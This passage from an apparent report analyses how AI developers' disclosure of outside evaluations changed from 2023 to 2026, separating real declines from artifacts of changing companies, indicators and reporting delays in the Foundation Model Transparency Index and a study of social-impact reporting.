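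The UK institute doesn't appear in the Opus 5.5 row either, but it was still testing Anthropic's models in 2026, including Mythos 5. The row covers only the card's summary and the launch announcement, so an assessor missing from both could be named in the body of the card.

Anthropic has also changed the format of its reporting. METR's most detailed published criticism of the company in 2026 is in its reviews of risk reports, which are separate from system cards. Comparing only system cards would therefore miss much of the increase in scrutiny. For both companies, assessors seem to have gained access between 2024 and 2026, while system cards have become a less complete record of their work.

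### Three editions of a transparency index

A researcher can avoid some of these problems by asking every company the same questions each year. The Foundation Model Transparency Index does roughly this, giving companies one point for each of 100 things they disclose about a leading model, from the electricity used in training to the rules for customers. In the first edition, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), the researchers said they would adjust the questions as the industry changed.

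*The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) used the same questions as the 2023 edition but gathered the answers differently. In 2023, the researchers searched for public information themselves. In 2024, they asked companies to submit reports, which could include facts the companies had never published. The average score rose from 37 to 58. New disclosures made during the process accounted for 14.2 points of the 2024 average, so without them it would have been about 44. Readers gained information, but the increase came from asking companies directly as well as from any change in what companies published unprompted.

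The 2025 edition changed much more.

| Edition | Companies | Who prepared the initial reports | Indicators | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | Researchers | Original 100 | 37 |
| May 2024 | 14 | Companies | Same 100 | 58 |
| December 2025 | 13 | Seven companies, with researchers preparing the other six | 9 unchanged, 36 adapted, 55 new | 40.69 |

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes the fall as a deterioration in transparency. Its headline figures are 58 and 40, though the second is 40.69 before rounding and appears as 41 on the index's website. But the set of companies scored also changed. The five that left after 2024 had averaged 62.6 that year, while the four newcomers, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI, averaged 21.5. The next table uses the published scores to separate the effect of this change from changes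 in the scores of the companies that stayed.

| Companies | 2024 mean | 2025 mean | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone scored that year | 57.9 | 40.7 | −17.2 |
| The nine scored in both years | 55.3 | 49.2 | −6.1 |
| The seven that prepared their own reports in both years | 56.0 | 54.1 | −1.9 |

Nearly two-thirds of the fall therefore comes from the change in companies. The last row leaves out Anthropic and Mistral, whose initial reports the researchers prepared in 2025. This matters because a company can reveal unpublished facts in its own report, whereas researchers can only find what is already public. (Anthropic did answer the researchers' questions later in the process.)

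Some companies' scores changed by much more than the small fall in the last row. IBM gained 31 points and Writer gained 16, while the other five companies lost points. Meta fell from 60 to 31 and OpenAI from 49 to 35. The scored models also changed. OpenAI was scored on GPT-4 in both 2023 and 2024, then on o3. Mistral lost 37 points after its scored model changed from one that anyone could download to a closed one.

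The totals don't show how much of the remaining fall comes from stricter questions. In earlier editions, a company could get a point for a vague description of its model's capabilities, but now it has to list the capabilities it specifically trained for. Wan and colleagues wanted disclosures to be more useful, which is a good reason to change a question, but a company that repeated its old answer could lose the point.

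Some companies disclosed less over time. AI21 Labs reported the size of its training data in 2024 but not in 2025, and OpenAI stopped naming the company that supplied its computing power. Neither example concerns outside testing.

Outside testing makes up very little of the index, so it has little effect on a company's total score. In 2023 and 2024, four of the 100 indicators covered third-party evaluation, one each for a model's capabilities, limitations, risks and safeguards against those risks. In 2025, two indicators dealt directly with outside risk evaluation. One covered whether the company discloses which outsiders evaluated the model before release, and the other covered whether it discloses whom it contracted to evaluate risks.

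Five of the 13 companies in the index disclosed their contracted risk evaluators in 2025: AI21 Labs, Amazon, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI. The other eight, including Google, Meta, xAI and Alibaba, didn't. Wan and colleagues added this indicator for the new edition, so there is no equivalent figure for 2024 and the index can't show whether companies became more or less open about outside evaluators between those two years.

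The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit reports also fell, from 74% for the 2024 edition to 30% for 2025, according to the website of Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). One company that declined in 2025 said its team was too busy. The drop is concerning because an index that relies on voluntary participation becomes harder to compare over time as companies leave.

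The December 2025 edition is still the latest on the website, and no 2026 edition seems to have appeared. Wan and colleagues expect the next scores to benefit from an EU law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. If so, the average could rise even if no company gives outsiders more access to its models.

### A falling score with no change in practice

New checklist questions can make a developer's disclosure appear to decline when it has not changed. In a hypothetical example, an organisation runs a checklist of ten yes-or-no items and, between two years, keeps four and replaces six. In both years, a developer hires the same firm for the same number of days and publishes the same account of the work.

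| Items | Points in year 1 | Points in year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Four items on both lists | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Six items on the old list only | 4 of 6 | – |
| Six items on the new list only | – | 1 of 6 |
| Total | 7 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

The developer's score falls from 70% to 40%. One of the old items might have covered whether outsiders tested the model, while its replacement covers who they were and how many days they had. The new item is better, but the developer's practice hasn't changed. On the four items that appear in both years, it scores 75% in both.

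Scoring only the unchanged items removes the false decline, but it can also hide a real one. If only the six replaced items concerned outside testing, and the developer stopped hiring the outside firm, its score on the other four would still be 75%. The real index has this problem because only nine of its 100 indicators stayed the same, and the two on outside risk evaluation are new.

A better method is to score the old report again using the new list. The developer would then get 4 out of 10 in both years, and a real cut in outside testing would show up as a lower score. This takes more work and can be unfair to a company that wrote its old report to answer the old questions, since it may have known the answers to the new ones too. The organisation could reduce this problem by permanently keeping a few basic questions, including who tested the model and for how long, and changing the rest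 as often as it liked.

### Developers and outsiders on social impacts

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) applies one scale to reports published over several years. It covers 186 reports that developers released with their models and 248 sources published after release. Of the later sources, 211 came entirely from third parties, 17 entirely from developers, and 20 contained results from both.

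The researchers scored each source on seven subjects: bias, sensitive content, unequal performance between groups, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data or moderate content. They gave 0 for no evaluation, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for concrete results with limited explanation, and 3 for enough detail to understand the evaluation. They adapted the scale for costs.

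Developers averaged 0.77, compared with 2.64 for third parties. The gap is probably real, but the comparison favors third parties. Reuel and her co-authors found third-party papers by searching for evaluations of each subject and kept only peer-reviewed ones. A paper on bias was therefore likely to score well on bias and didn't get a zero for ignoring electricity use, whereas a developer's report got a zero for every subject it left out.

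The trend in developers' own reporting is more useful here. The averages below combine the study's quarterly figures for reports released with models, weighted by number of models.

| Year | Models | All seven subjects | Bias | Environmental costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 17 | 0.84 | 0.94 | 1.71 |
| 2023 | 38 | 0.58 | 0.87 | 0.58 |
| 2024 | 74 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| 2025, to September | 47 | 0.42 | 0.57 | 0.23 |

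Reporting on environmental impact fell furthest. Part of the decline could come from new companies entering the sample, as it did in the transparency index. But the researchers also found declines between successive models from the same company. Meta reported on bias in detail for its OPT, Llama 1 and Llama 2 models, then mentioned it only vaguely for its most recent release. Google and Anthropic showed similar trends.

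Interviews with ten people from model developers suggest some reasons for the falling scores. One person at a for-profit company said that bias wasn't a priority in the current political climate and was "something we downplay". Another said the environment had become a touchy subject, so companies reported nothing rather than look bad. If these accounts are typical, developers may know more about these subjects than they publish, and the falling scores would reflect a change in disclosure more than a change in testing.

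Third-party work didn't follow the same trend. When the researchers combined all evaluations, including those by outsiders, the level of detail spiked in 2024 and then moved in different directions across the seven subjects. Outsiders can partly fill the gap on bias by testing a public model themselves, but not the gaps on electricity use or moderators' pay, because only the developer has those records.

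The study doesn't show how outside testing for dangerous abilities changed. The researchers excluded joint work between developers and assessors such as METR, Apollo Research and the UK institute, because it concerned other subjects. A company could therefore have improved its reporting on biological weapons while its scores fell.

### Reports that arrive late

Google opened an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025 and published a model card about three weeks later, two months before the model became generally available in June. Google said that the model was still experimental and that it would provide documentation at general availability. The card was therefore late if counted from the March release but early if counted from the June one. Sixty British parliamentarians later accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments, which Google denied.

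Google's distinction makes little difference to someone who was already using the model in March. It also makes it easy for companies to postpone a report, because they decide when a model stops being experimental. For this purpose, the most sensible release date is the first day members of the public could use the model.

One indicator in the transparency index gives a company a point only if it evaluated a model's risks before releasing it and published the results at launch. Only AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI got the point in 2025. Google, which the researchers scored on Gemini 2.5, did not. An excellent report published a month late gets the same score on this indicator as no report. That is fair to a customer choosing a model on launch day, but harsh as a judgement of the testing.

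Outside findings are often published after the developer's own report. AISI published its findings on Astra 25 days after OpenAI released the model and its system card, and OpenAI was still updating the card the next day. A copy of the card saved on launch day would therefore differ from one saved at the end of the month. METR's reviews of the Claude Opus 4.6 risk report also came out weeks after the model's release.

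These delays can create an apparent decline at the end of any time series. Suppose outsiders eventually publish findings on eight of the ten models released each quarter, five before the quarter ends and three in the next quarter. A researcher who counts at the end of each quarter will find eight for every earlier quarter and five for the latest one. When she updates her figures three months later, the drop will disappear from that quarter and appear in the new one.

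A researcher can compare releases fairly by counting disclosures over the same period after each one. For example, she could count what appeared within 30 days of release, then count again at six months. AISI's post on Astra would be missing from a launch-day count but included in the 30-day one. The 30-day count would cover what customers could know early on, and the six-month count would cover how much outside work had become public by then. She would also need to save each version of a system card, because a developer can add an assessor's findings later without changing the release date on the cover.

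Indexes also lag behind current disclosures. The 2025 transparency index scored OpenAI on o3, its leading model in May, when the researchers asked companies to choose a model for scoring. By the time they published the results in December, OpenAI had released GPT-5, with a new system card and additional outside assessors that the score did not reflect.
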